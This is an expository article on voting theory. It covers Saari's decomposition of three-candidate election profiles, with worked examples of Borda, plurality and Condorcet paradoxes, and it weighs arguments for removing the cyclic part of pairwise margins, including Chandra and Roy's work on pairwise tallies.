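The ranking part of the margins comes from the Basic part of the profile, and the cyclic part comes from the Condorcet part. Without a Condorcet part, pairwise votes can't form a cycle or disagree with the Borda count. Without a Reversal part, all positional methods agree. The parts can also be identified by the ties they produce, without using orthogonality. A profile produces a tie in every pair exactly when it contains only Kernel and Reversal parts. It produces a complete tie under every positional method exactly when it contains only Kernel and Condorcet parts.

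Even a unanimous electorate contains all four parts. A single ABC ballot is one third of Basic A plus one sixth of Basic B, minus one sixth of Reversal B, plus one sixth each of the Condorcet and Kernel vectors. The Condorcet part accounts for the third of a vote that Zwicker found in each margin. The Reversal part is why B and C tie at zero under plurality even though every voter prefers B to C. The Basic part alone would put B half a point ahead of C, and the Reversal part cancels that lead.

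### Building a paradox

The Condorcet and Reversal parts affect different methods, so we can choose a Borda ranking first and then change the plurality and pairwise results separately. Saari constructs a 54-voter profile this way in four steps.

| Step | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic A + 2 × Basic C | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| add 3 × Reversal B | −7 | 4 | 5 | −5 | 2 | 1 |
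| subtract 2 × Condorcet | −9 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| add 9 × Kernel | 0 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

After the first step, every method gives the ranking CAB. In every positional method, C leads A by 3 points and A leads B by 3. In pairwise votes, C beats A by 4, A beats B by 4 and C beats B by 8.

The second step raises B's plurality score by 6 and lowers A's and C's by 3 each. This moves B from last place to first under plurality but doesn't change the Borda or pairwise results. The third step reduces A's margin over B and C's margin over A by 4 votes each, which turns both contests into ties. It also raises C's margin over B by 4, to 12. The last step removes the negative numbers.

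The finished profile, (0, 15, 12, 6, 9, 12), has these results:

- The Borda scores are 60 for C, 54 for A and 48 for B, so the ranking is CAB.
- The plurality scores are 21 for B, 18 for C and 15 for A, so the ranking is BCA.
- A ties B and C at 27:27, and C beats B by 33:21.

A ties with both B and C, but B and C don't tie with each other, so the pairwise results form neither a cycle nor a consistent ranking. Subtracting a third copy of the Condorcet vector, with one more Kernel vector to keep the numbers non-negative, gives the profile (0, 17, 12, 8, 9, 14). The pairwise results now form a cycle, in which B beats A by 31:29, A beats C by 31:29 and C beats B by 37:23. The Borda and plurality rankings are unchanged.

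An online exercise from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) uses the same method to make a Condorcet winner lose a positional vote. It subtracts three copies of Reversal A, adds one of Basic B and adds four of the Kernel vector, which gives the profile (1, 0, 9, 1, 2, 11). B beats each rival 14 to 10. But if second place is worth 0.7 points, A wins with 15 points to B's 14.4, because A is second on 20 of the 24 ballots, though first on only one.

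Saari also used the parts to refute a conjecture about strategic voting that Grofman and Niou had brought to his attention. The conjecture was that voters can't manipulate plurality voting when the plurality winner is also the Condorcet winner. In the profile (4, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2), A wins under plurality with 6 votes to B's 5 and C's 4, and beats each rival by 8 votes to 7. But the two CBA voters, who prefer B to A, can vote for B instead of C, and B then wins by 7 votes to 6.

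### How large the Condorcet part must be

The Condorcet part doesn't always change the majority ranking. Saari worked out exactly when it does. Suppose the Borda ranking is ABC. Setting the amount of Basic C to zero leaves a copies of Basic A and b of Basic B, with a > b > 0. Let γ be the amount of the Condorcet vector. The margins are then

- A over B: 4(a − b) + 2γ
- B over C: 4b + 2γ
- A over C: 4a − 2γ.

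Each margin changes sign at one value of γ. The results depend on the gap a − b between first and second place in the Borda ranking and the gap b between second and third.

| Value of γ | Pairwise result |
|---|---|
| between −2 × the smaller gap and 2a | ABC, as in the Borda count |
| between −2 × the larger gap and −2 × the smaller gap | a different ranking |
| above 2a | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
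| below −2 × the larger gap | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |

In the second row, if a − b is the smaller gap, the majority ranking is BAC, so B is the Condorcet winner although A wins the Borda count. This happens exactly when γ lies between −2b and −2(a − b). If b is the smaller gap, the majority ranking is ACB. A is then both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, but B replaces C as the Condorcet loser.

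At each bound, at least one pair is tied. If the gaps are unequal and γ is −2 times the smaller gap, the result is a ranking with two candidates tied, which Saari counts as a disagreement with the Borda count. He also includes −2 times the larger gap in this range, but the results there don't form a ranking. For example, if the larger gap is b, B beats A and A beats C, but B only ties C. If the two gaps are equal, the range disappears.

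The bounds also apply to the Borda rankings BCA and CAB once the candidates are relabelled. For ACB, CBA and BAC, the sign of γ must change too, because these rankings belong to the opposite triple.

Zwicker's condition for the absence of a cycle, Borda dominance, gives the same bounds for cycles, but in different units. The spin is 6γ, and the difference between two candidates' sums of margins is 12 times the difference between their Basic amounts. Saari notes that Zwicker pointed out the 1991 paper to him while Saari was revising his own.

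We can check this with the profile (14, 3, 11, 0, 11, 3), which Saari built from two copies of Basic A, one of Basic B, five of the Condorcet vector and seven of the Kernel. Here a = 2 and b = 1, so both gaps are 1. The rankings should agree if γ is between −2 and 4, and there should be a cycle if γ is below −2 or above 4. Since γ = 5, we expect the cycle A→B→C→A.

In the ballots, A beats B by 28:14, B beats C by 28:14 and C beats A by 22:20. These margins match the formulas, which give 4 + 10 = 14 for both A over B and B over C, and 8 − 10 = −2 for A over C. The Borda ranking is still ABC, with scores of 48, 42 and 36. Because there is no Reversal part, every other positional method also ranks the candidates ABC.

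With the same Basic part and γ = 3, the profile could be (10, 3, 7, 0, 7, 3). A then beats C by 16:14, and the majority ranking is ABC. With γ = −3, Saari gets (3, 8, 0, 5, 0, 8), where B beats A by 13:11, A beats C by 19:5 and C beats B by 13:11. These results form a cycle opposite to the first one, and this cycle requires a smaller Condorcet part.

To make the Condorcet and Borda winners differ without a cycle, Saari takes a = 5/3, b = 4/3 and γ = −5/3. This γ lies between the bounds −8/3 and −2/3, so B should be the Condorcet winner. Adding three copies of the Kernel vector gives the profile (3, 5, 0, 3, 1, 6). B beats each rival by 10:8, but A wins under every positional method. Condorcet had produced an example of this kind to argue against Borda's method. With the decomposition, one can construct many more by leaving out the Reversal part and choosing γ so that the Condorcet winner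 isn't first in the Borda count.

A similar calculation shows that if the Borda ranking is ABC, all positional methods agree exactly when the Reversal amounts of A and B differ by less than a − b and those of B and C differ by less than b. Otherwise, some choice of s makes two candidates tie or switch order. A three-candidate profile can give up to seven rankings as s varies, counting those with ties.

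### Taking an election apart

The split also works in the other direction. Saari gives a six-by-six matrix that converts a profile into the amounts of each part. The calculation can also use totals that are easy to count:

- γ is the number of voters with rankings ABC, BCA or CAB, minus the number with the other three rankings, divided by 6.
- The Basic amount for A minus that for B is the difference between their sums of margins, divided by 12.
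- The Reversal amount for A minus that for B is B's number of second places minus A's, divided by 6.

In the 70-voter election, the Basic amounts are 5/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C, and γ is 11⅔, seven times the bound for a cycle.

The Reversal part matters more in Borda's example of 21 voters, where A wins under plurality but loses both pairwise contests. An even split would give each candidate 7 first places. The Basic part moves 2½ of these from A to C, because C is the strongest candidate in the pairwise tallies. The Reversal part moves 3½ from C to A. This leaves A with 8 votes, B with 7 and C with 6. A has no second places, B has 7 and C has 14, so if a second place is worth one seventh of a point, all three candidates have 8 points. If it is worth more, the ranking is CBA, as in the pairwise contests.

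In another of Saari's profiles, each of three methods elects a different candidate. Its 114 voters are (33, 0, 25, 17, 14, 25). A beats each rival by 58:56 and is the Condorcet winner. B wins the Borda count with 128 points to A's 116 and C's 98. C wins under plurality, with 42 votes to B's 39 and A's 33. This profile consists of

- 3 copies of Basic A and 5 of Basic B, which put B first and C last under every method
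- 6 copies of Reversal C, which add 12 to C's plurality score and take 6 from each rival's
- 5 copies of the Condorcet vector, which turn B's 8-vote margin over A into a 2-vote win for A
- 19 copies of the Kernel vector, which affect nothing but the number of voters.

No positional method elects A here, because A scores 6 points less than B for every value of s. C wins if s is less than 1/12, and B wins if s is greater.

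Sen's condition rules out majority cycles, but the Condorcet part can still be large enough to decide a pairwise contest. Suppose six voters have the ranking ABC, six have CAB and one has BAC. Nobody ranks A last, so there can't be a cycle, but γ is 11/6. The majority ranking is ABC, while the Borda ranking is ACB. In the ranking part of the margins, C leads B by 8/3. The cyclic part favors B by 11/3, so B wins by one vote.

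### Four or more candidates

*Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (Saari, 2000) extends the account of pairwise votes to any number of candidates. Saari's companion paper of the same title and year does the same for positional methods. Both papers also explain how rankings change when a candidate enters or withdraws.

The profile space has one dimension for each possible ranking of the n candidates. That makes n! dimensions, which is 24 for four candidates, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, describe how little of this space affects the pairwise tallies. They look for parts of the space that stay in place when the candidates swap names. Three such parts, with 1, n − 1 and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions, determine the tallies. The first records the number of voters, the second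 produces the ranking part of the margins and the third produces the cyclic part. The Borda count depends only on the first two.

For three candidates, these parts are Saari's Kernel, Basic and Condorcet parts, which have 1, 2 and 1 dimensions. The remaining two dimensions are the Reversal part. For four candidates, pairwise tallies depend on 7 of the 24 dimensions, and for ten they depend on 46 of more than 3.6 million.

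Positional methods use more of the space. If one method's points can't be turned into another's by rescaling or adding a constant, the parts of the profile that separate the candidates under the two methods don't overlap. *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* shows how far the results can diverge when four candidates are ranked by three methods: plurality voting, a method that gives one point to each voter's top two, and a method that gives one point to each voter's top three. For any three rankings of the candidates, some profile produces those rankings under the three methods, respectively.

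Together, the positional methods for four candidates use 10 dimensions, including the one that records the number of voters. The cyclic part of the margins adds three. The remaining 11 dimensions affect neither the pairwise votes nor any positional vote among the four candidates, but some of them matter if a candidate withdraws.

If four voters have the rankings ABCD, DCBA, BADC and CDAB, each candidate appears once in each place, so every positional method gives a four-way tie. The first two ballots are opposites, as are the last two, so every pairwise contest is tied as well. If D withdraws, the ballots become ABC, CBA, BAC and CAB. C then wins under plurality with two votes, while A and B get one each. If C withdraws instead, D wins with two votes. The Borda count remains tied in both cases because the remaining pairwise contests are still tied.

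A candidate's withdrawal can change the Borda order of the remaining candidates only if the margins have a cyclic part, as in the four-cycle that became the ranking ABC when D withdrew. The margins from these four ballots have no cyclic part, so a plurality ranking can be unstable for reasons that don't affect the Borda count.

Kamwa and Merlin (2014) point out in *Scoring Rules over Subsets of Alternatives* that earlier research on withdrawals mostly compared positional rankings with pairwise votes. They study how four-candidate rankings relate to three-candidate ones.

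Some differences between electorates don't affect any of these results. Starting from ABCD, an even number of swaps between neighbours can produce 12 of the 24 rankings. If one voter holds each of these 12, every positional method gives a complete tie, even after one or two candidates withdraw. The same is true if one voter holds each of the other 12. *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes. I* (2000) calls the space of profiles that produce only complete ties the "universal kernel". With three candidates, it contains only multiples of the Kernel vector.

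With four candidates, opposite ballots also no longer account for all the differences between positional methods. With three, the Borda count and its rescaled versions are the only positional methods in which a ballot and its reverse always cancel. With four, other methods have this property, such as one that gives 6, 5, 1 and 0 points. A candidate ranked first on one ballot and last on its reverse gets 6 points in total, and so does a candidate ranked second on one and third on the other. This method can still disagree with the Borda count, even though opposite ballots cancel in both.

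The bounds on the Condorcet part also become harder to state. With three candidates, one number, γ, describes the whole part, and a few intervals cover every case. More candidates require several numbers, each pairwise contest depends on its own combination of them, and a cycle can involve only some of the candidates. The variety of positional outcomes grows even faster. By Saari's count, a single ten-candidate profile can produce more than 84 million different rankings, including ties, as the points for each place vary.

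## The case for removing the whole cyclic part

The Borda count discards the cyclic part of the margins in every election, even when the majority results already form a ranking. Saari thinks this is right. He calls the Condorcet winner "seriously flawed" as a standard, and argues that the pairwise vote is at fault whenever the Borda and Condorcet winners differ. His reasons rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

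### Ballots that should cancel

In the Condorcet triple ABC, BCA and CAB, each candidate is first once, second once and last once. Saari concludes that the three ballots together favour no candidate and should cancel, just as a vote for A and a vote for B cancel in a two-candidate election.

The argument assumes anonymity, which means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot, and neutrality, which means that renaming the candidates changes the result only by the same renaming. Suppose we rename A as B, B as C and C as A. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB become BCA, CAB and ABC, which are the same three ballots held by different voters. The result must stay the same by anonymity, but by neutrality B must take A's place, C must take B's and A must take C's. Both can hold only if the three candidates tie.

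The renaming also leaves a majority cycle unchanged, so symmetry rules out the cycle only if the result has to be a ranking. Concluding from a tie among three voters that their ballots should have no effect in a larger electorate requires the further principle that a group that is completely tied on its own shouldn't change the result of a group it joins. H. P. Young's axioms for the Borda count include a principle of this kind.

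Saari applies the idea to the 33-voter election in which five Condorcet triples turn A's lead over B into a one-vote win for B. He treats the triples as one source of information, which favours nobody, and the other 18 voters as a second, which has a clear ranking. He objects that pooling the two makes B the Condorcet winner. A defender of majority rule can answer that ten of the fifteen voters in the triples prefer B to A, and that their preference still counts even though their ballots happen to be part of a cycle.

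Cancelling triples doesn't single out the Borda count, because every positional method does it. Saari therefore also requires a ballot and its reverse to cancel, which rules out the other positional methods for three candidates. Anyone who rejects this condition has to decide whether two voters with the rankings ABC and CBA should put B behind A and C or ahead of them, and by how much. Defenders of plurality voting will find that hard to answer. Defenders of majority rule can accept the condition, since opposite ballots also cancel in pairwise votes, so they disagree with Saari only about the triples.

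### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet used the following election to argue against Borda's method.

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 30 | 1 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. The Borda scores are 109 for B, 101 for A and 33 for C.

Changing the points doesn't help A. B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 and 39. If a first place is worth 1 point and a second place is worth s points, B leads A by 8 × (1 − s), so A catches up only when a second place counts as much as a first. Condorcet considered this a fault in every positional method.

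Saari draws the opposite lesson. The ballots contain ten complete triples of ABC, BCA and CAB, and one complete mirror triple. Cancelling these removes 33 voters, of whom 21 prefer A to B and 12 prefer B to A. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 rank the candidates BAC and 20 rank them ABC, so B beats A, and C is last on every ballot. A's one-vote victory over B in the full election therefore depends on ballots that, as a group, treat the three candidates alike.

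The cyclic part is small here, at 6⅓ votes in each contest. It accounts for about 2.5% of the squared length of the margins, compared with 99% in the 70-voter election. It still matters because it is larger than B's lead over A in the ranking part, which is only 5⅓ votes.

The 48 leftover ballots still have a cyclic part, but it now helps B against A by 2⅔ votes, and B wins with or without it.

In other elections, the difference between cancelling triples and removing the whole cyclic part is more serious. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA. A is the first choice of a majority and beats each rival by 3 to 2, but the Borda count elects B by 7 points to A's 6. The margins have a cyclic part of 5/3 in each contest, and removing it puts B ahead, even though the five ballots contain no triples or opposite pairs to cancel. The symmetry argument is most persuasive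 in cases like Condorcet's, where the triples consist of real ballots. To cover every case, it has to apply to fractions of ballots.

### What pairwise tallies leave out

A pairwise contest records only how each voter orders two candidates. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could vote in all three contests, but couldn't fill in a Borda ballot or even name a favourite. Saari argues that pairwise voting therefore loses the information that voters are rational, meaning that their preferences form rankings.

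In a Condorcet triple, each step of the cycle A→B→C→A has one voter who disagrees with it. The tallies don't depend on how we divide these three disagreements among the three voters, so five different groups of voters could produce the same tallies.

| Disagreements per voter | The three voters |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| 1, 2, 0 | ABC, CBA, one with the cycle |
| 1, 2, 0 | BCA, ACB, one with the cycle |
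| 1, 2, 0 | CAB, BAC, one with the cycle |
| 0, 0, 3 | two with the cycle, one with the opposite cycle |

In the middle three groups, two voters hold opposite rankings and the cyclic voter breaks the tie. In the last group, two cyclic voters outnumber one with the opposite cycle. Saari considers a cycle the natural result for these four groups and a tie the natural result for the first. Since all five groups have the same pairwise tallies, he says, the pairwise vote gives the result that fits most of them, even though their cyclic voters don't exist. He makes the same criticism of every method that uses pairwise tallies, follows the majority ranking when the margins add up, and sometimes disagrees with the Borda count.

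But voters in an election submit rankings, so we know that none of the ballots is cyclic, which leaves only the first group. The Borda count can't separate the five groups either, because its scores also depend only on the pairwise tallies. Adding up the pairwise votes gives each candidate three votes in every row of the table.

Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, acknowledges that the Borda count can be used with cyclic preferences in this way and that it cancels them, leaving a tie. The paper is a reply to the philosopher Mathias Risse, who rejects both Saari's criticism of majority rule and his case for Borda. If Borda turns two cyclic voters and one opponent into a tie, it gives a different answer from the same data without recovering the lost information, and the reason to prefer that answer has to come from the symmetry of the triple.

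Saari also suggests interpreting the cyclic part as the share of the electorate that votes as if it had cyclic preferences. In the 70-voter election, this would be 23⅓ voters. But the cyclic part would be the same size if all 70 voters had the ranking ABC, and it is hard to see why a third of a unanimous electorate should count as voting cyclically.

The argument works better as a complaint about judging each pair in isolation. Saari compares two elections with three voters and five candidates.

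| Voter | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ACDEB | CDEAB |
| 2 | CDEBA | BCDEA |
| 3 | AEDCB | EDCAB |

Each voter orders A and B the same way in both elections, so A beats B by 2 to 1 each time. Saari finds A's win reasonable in the first election, where two voters put A first and B last, but doubtful in the second, where those two voters put A just above B and the other puts B first and A last. A leads B in Borda score by 8 to 1 in the first election but trails by 4 to 2 in the second. This difference is an advantage of the Borda count only if the number of candidates a voter ranks between A and B indicates how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. That number might instead reflect how many similar candidates ran.

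Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, compares pairwise contests to silos, or departments that don't share what they know. He gives an example with 30 voters:

- 10 rank the candidates Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred
- 10 rank them Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann
- 10 rank them Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann, Barb.

Suppose the group holds one contest at a time and the winner stays in. Deanna beats Elaine unanimously, then loses unanimously to Connie. Barb beats Connie, Ann beats Barb and Fred beats Ann, each by 20 to 10. Fred wins, although all 30 voters prefer Connie, Deanna and Elaine to him. If we instead add up each candidate's votes across all 15 possible contests, Connie has 120, Barb and Deanna 90 each, Ann and Elaine 60 each, and Fred 30.

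The example is a strong objection to holding contests in sequence, but a weaker one to majority rule in general. Condorcet's own rule discards the smallest majorities first, so it would keep the unanimous votes against Fred and couldn't elect him. A method can use all the contests together without removing the whole cyclic part.

### The nearest scores

Saari's accuracy argument relies on the ranking part being the set of additive margins closest to the real ones. Plurality, approval voting and the Borda count all score each candidate, and differences between scores are always additive. Saari concludes that Borda's outcome is the most accurate of all those given by scores.

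He models the data as the desired outcome plus an error, as in a laboratory. In one of his examples, which compares the temperatures of three objects, B measures 1 degree warmer than A and 3 warmer than C, but A measures 9 warmer than C. If each object has a single temperature, the first two readings imply that A is only 2 degrees warmer than C, so at least one reading is wrong. A standard repair spreads the 7-degree discrepancy evenly over the three readings, which makes A the warmest.

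Vote margins can be exact. In Condorcet's election, 41 people ranked A above B and 40 ranked B above A, and the margins fail to add up even though nobody miscounted. We can call the cyclic part an error only if we already believe that correct margins would be additive.

The result also depends on how we measure distance. The table compares the ranking part of Condorcet's example with another set of additive margins, which adjusts only the B–C contest and so keeps A's two victories as they were.

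| Contest | Actual margin | Ranking part | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −5⅓ | 1 |
| B over C | 57 | 50⅔ | 38 |
| A over C | 39 | 45⅓ | 39 |
| Sum of squared differences | | 120⅓ | 361 |
| Sum of differences, ignoring sign | | 19 | 19 |

The ranking part is closer by squared distance, which penalises one large change more than several small ones, and also by the size of the largest single change. But if we add up the changes, the ranking part and the alternative are equally close, and the alternative puts A first. ABC also does better than BAC if the aim is to go against as few pairwise votes as possible, since it goes against 73 and BAC goes against 74. The accuracy argument gives a unique answer once we ask for scores and choose squared distance, but it doesn't justify requiring either in an election.

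If 30 people all have the ranking ABC, removing the cyclic part leaves a ranking part in which A leads C by 40. Saari regards this as an improvement because A now leads C by more than A leads B, as the unanimous ranking suggests. But 30 voters can't produce a margin of 40, so "accurate" can't mean that the new margins describe the votes better in every respect.

### Arrow's theorem without a Condorcet part

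Saari proves that Arrow's conditions no longer conflict if we allow only profiles with no Condorcet part. On these profiles, pairwise majority voting and the Borda count give the same ranking and satisfy all the other conditions.

When the margins add up (A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C), the gap between two candidates' Borda scores is proportional to the margin between them. Their Borda order therefore depends only on how voters compare the two, as independence requires. Other positional methods still violate independence because of the Reversal part.

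However, the restriction excludes many profiles. With three candidates, a profile has no Condorcet part only if equal numbers of voters have rankings from the two opposite triples. An electorate with an odd number of voters can't meet this condition, and if an electorate does meet it, one voter joining or leaving always breaks it. Even unanimous electorates are excluded, although they can't produce a majority cycle.

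Saari defends the restriction by comparing it with the economist Duncan Black's condition that there is some candidate whom nobody ranks last. Excluding the Condorcet part is milder in the sense that it leaves five of the six dimensions of profile space, while Black's condition leaves four. However, Saari's restriction requires an exact balance between two triples, which would be a coincidence. Black's condition can hold for a reason, such as voters agreeing on who is the centrist, and it still holds when another such voter is added.

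Saari also offers a version that excludes no ballots. It computes all the pairwise margins and then removes their cyclic part. This always yields a ranking, but it violates Arrow's independence condition. For example, in Condorcet's 81-voter election, B finishes ahead of A only because B beats C by more than A does.

Saari answers that independence is a poor requirement. He proves that a method satisfies it exactly when the method is equivalent to a set of separate rules, one for each pair. In his example, a company is choosing a city for a factory. Taxes and land put Boston above Chicago and Chicago above Atlanta, while parking puts Atlanta above Boston. Each comparison may be sensible, but separate rules don't ensure that the three form a consistent ranking. He also proves a stronger theorem that replaces Arrow's unanimity condition with the weaker condition that no pair has a fixed result.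 He interprets Arrow's theorem as showing the limits of separate pairwise comparisons, not of voting in general.

This is a fair description of what independence requires, and it shows that violating independence isn't automatically a defect. But independence also stops voters from changing the order of A and B just by moving C up or down their ballots. Someone can accept Saari's theorem and still consider losing this protection a serious drawback.

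### Cycles on a twisted surface

Recent work in topology also traces Arrow's theorem to cycles. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) builds on Yuliy Baryshnikov's model, which turns rankings into a surface. With three candidates there are six possible pairwise preferences, such as "A over B", and each is a point. A ranking contains three of them, so it forms a triangle. The triangles for the six possible rankings join into a closed band, whose two edges correspond to the two opposite cycles.

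If cycles are acceptable results, as they are in rock-paper-scissors, we can fill in each edge with its own triangle, and the band becomes a sphere. If the result has to be transitive, a cycle is a contradiction. "A over B" and "B over C" imply "A over C", which reverses a step in the cycle. Repeating this for the other steps produces the opposite cycle. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the two cycles as one object and glue the edges together. Because the edges run in opposite directions, this requires a twist. The result is a Klein bottle or, with the cycle filled in, a projective plane. Both surfaces are non-orientable, which means a clockwise arrow can travel around a loop and come back pointing anticlockwise.

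They use this to restate Arrow's theorem in terms of whether a surface derived from a voting method is orientable. They also build on D'Antoni's proof that any method satisfying unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship must produce a cycle for some profile. This makes Arrow's theorem a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox and supports Saari's view that cycles cause the trouble.

The topological model offers only limited support for Saari's remedy of removing the whole cyclic part. In his decomposition, opposite cycles have opposite signs and measurable sizes, so equal amounts cancel, whereas in the topological model they are the same contradiction and have no size. The model locates the obstacle to a consistent ranking, but it gives no reason to subtract the cyclic part from an election in which majorities already form a ranking.

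### The comparison with other positional methods

Much of Saari's recent case for the Borda count concerns its advantages over other positional methods. In one example, 100 voters rank five actors, and all put Smith second. Smith beats every rival in pairwise votes, which makes him the Condorcet winner, but he has no first places, so he comes last under plurality. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, drops Smith first and elects C. The Borda count elects Smith with 300 points and puts C last with 133. The example is evidence against plurality, but Borda and Condorcet methods both elect Smith, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

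Saari also compares how consistent the methods are when candidates drop out. Seven candidates can form 120 groups of two or more. For almost every choice of positional methods, including plurality, we can assign any ranking to each group, and some profile will produce all 120 rankings at once. The Borda count allows fewer inconsistencies. Any that it allows can also occur under every other positional method, and with seven candidates plurality allows more than 10^50 times as many. These figures count the possible inconsistencies without measuring how likely they are. They also leave out pairwise majority voting, which can produce cycles but never changes the order of two candidates when a third withdraws.

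Saari expected the Borda count to be easy to manipulate through strategic voting, but found that it is the positional method least likely to be manipulated successfully. He attributes this to its equally spaced points, which leave fewer elections close enough for a dishonest ballot to change the result. This finding also covers only positional methods, so it doesn't show whether Borda is harder to manipulate than Condorcet-consistent methods.

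Saari's argument about compromise does address majority rule. When a group is deciding a single issue, a proposal at the middle voter's position can't lose a majority vote. With two or more issues, there is generally no such proposal, and a series of majority votes can lead far from what the voters want. Saari reports that the Borda count is the only positional method that avoids this problem. He adds that Emerson, who tried various methods with divided groups, found that only Borda and close variants brought people together.

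Saari has used such a variant himself. At Northwestern University he chaired a committee that had to hire four people from more than 1,000 applicants. Ranking every applicant would have been impossible, so each member ranked only four, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Everyone accepted the result of the first vote. But since all other applicants got zero points, the points weren't equally spaced over the whole list. The totals therefore didn't match the pairwise votes, and the committee's ranking may have differed from the one that removing the cyclic part would give.

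## Removing Condorcet effects when only the tallies are known

Splitting a profile into Saari's parts requires every voter's full ranking. But Chandra and Roy point out in *On removing Condorcet effects from pairwise election tallies* (2013) that the pairwise scores are often the only data available for choosing a winner. They propose a method that is easy to implement and uses only these scores to remove or reduce the Condorcet effects. An early version of the paper was titled *On reducing the influence of Condorcet cycles from pairwise election data* (Roy and Chandra, 2010).

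In *On removing the Condorcet influence from pairwise elections data*, Chandra and Roy (2010) attribute the effects to what they call Condorcet profiles, which extend the Condorcet triple to any number of candidates. With four candidates, an example is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where each candidate holds each place once. Chandra and Roy argue from this symmetry that such ballots amount to a complete tie, so removing their influence "should not matter". They add that removal is justified because these profiles make pairwise methods conflict and reverse positional rankings when candidates enter or leave. The two claims are consistent only if "should not matter" refers to who deserves to win, because removal can change who does win, as it did in Condorcet's 81-voter election, where B replaced A.

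Chandra and Roy also think the established ways of decomposing a profile are too complex to be of much use, even when every ranking is known. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways but form only 45 pairs. Saari's matrix, which is six-by-six for three candidates, would have about 13 trillion entries for ten. With 10,000 voters, at least 99.7% of the possible rankings would have no voters.

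The cyclic part of the margins can be removed without decomposing the whole profile. With ten candidates, this takes ten sums of margins and a subtraction for each of the 45 pairs, and the remaining margins give the Borda ranking. Anyone who has complete tallies and wants to remove the whole cyclic part can therefore count Borda points instead. A method that only reduces the cyclic part may produce a different ranking, and it then needs a justification for leaving the rest in.

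### Triples that the tallies don't reveal

The tallies determine the size of the cyclic part, but not how many Condorcet triples the ballots contain. Suppose four voters have the rankings ABC, BCA, CAB and BAC. The first three ballots form a triple. The last two are opposites, so they cancel in every pairwise contest, and we can replace them with another opposite pair, ABC and CBA, without changing any tally. The electorate now has two ABC voters, one BCA and one CBA, and contains no triple. In both electorates, A ties with B and with C, and B beats C by 3 to 1.

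With three candidates, the only way to change the profile without changing the tallies is to replace pairs of voters who hold opposite rankings with other such pairs. The margins determine how many more voters hold each ranking than its reverse. In the 70-voter election, these differences are 25 for ABC, 23 for BCA and 22 for CAB. They add up to 70, so there are no opposite pairs to replace and only one profile fits the tallies.

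More profiles fit the tallies of Condorcet's 81-voter election. There are 29 more ABC voters than CBA, 9 more BCA than ACB and 19 more BAC than CAB, which accounts for 57 voters. The other 24 must form 12 opposite pairs, and there are 91 ways to divide these among the three kinds of pair. Here are Condorcet's profile and two others with the same tallies.

| ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA | Complete triples |
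|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 1 | ten of ABC, BCA, CAB and one mirror triple |
| 35 | 6 | 19 | 15 | 0 | 6 | six mirror triples |
| 41 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 12 | none |

All three profiles have the same pairwise results, the same Borda scores and the same cyclic part. Saari attributes A's one-vote victory over B to triples that ought to cancel, but this explanation fits only Condorcet's own profile. The last profile has no triples to cancel, and a majority of its voters, 41 of 81, rank A first. Someone who has only the tallies can't tell which of these elections took place, so the case for subtracting the cyclic part from tallies can't depend on finding actual triples in the ballots.

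With four or more candidates, different combinations of cycles can produce the same cyclic part of the tallies. For example, the four-cycle A→B→C→D→A is the sum of A→B→C→A and A→C→D→A, but it is also the sum of A→B→D→A and B→C→D→B. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, look for the combination with the fewest three-cycles. They show that several combinations can tie for the fewest, though they expect this to be rare in practice. They also assume that the simplest combination generated the data, which they concede is generally impossible to test directly. A method that picks out particular cycles has to choose among the combinations, but a method that subtracts the whole cyclic part does not, since the total is the same however we divide it.

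### Measuring opposite ballots

Roy and Chandra later returned to full ballots with Kuan Chuen Wu in *Uncovering the "will of the people"* (Roy, Wu and Chandra, 2014). They ask when a profile has a ranking that doesn't depend on the voting method, and what it means when different methods give different rankings. Their decomposition works for any number of candidates, and they applied it to ballots from city council elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

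A 2015 paper by Roy, Wu and Chandra with the same main title turns the approach into a measure of polarization. It defines a society as polarized if sizeable groups of voters hold rankings that reverse each other, and gives a technique for extracting the weight of every such pair of groups. The Cambridge ballots showed increasing polarization. The 2014 paper describes this as evidence about a section of American voters, but one city's council elections are limited evidence for that.

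*The Will of the People* (Roy, Wu and Chandra, 2019) connects these groups to the differences between plurality and the Borda count. Those differences come from components in which as many voters rank a given candidate first as last, and as many hold a ranking as hold its reverse. With three candidates, this describes Saari's Reversal part.

Pairwise tallies are a poor substitute for ballots here because they don't show what voters disagree about. In Condorcet's election, the tallies show that there are 12 opposite pairs, but not which rankings are in them. In his own profile, ten of the pairs are CAB against BAC, which differ most over B and C. In the profile without triples, all 12 are ABC against CBA, which differ most over A and C. A city's voters could therefore split into quite different camps without changing the pairwise results.

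### Deleting triples or subtracting the cyclic part

"Removing the Condorcet effect" can mean deleting complete triples from the ballots, or projection, which subtracts the whole cyclic part from the margins. In the 70-voter election, for example, deleting the 22 triples leaves three ABC voters and one BCA voter. Neither operation, as used here, is a reconstruction of Chandra and Roy's method.

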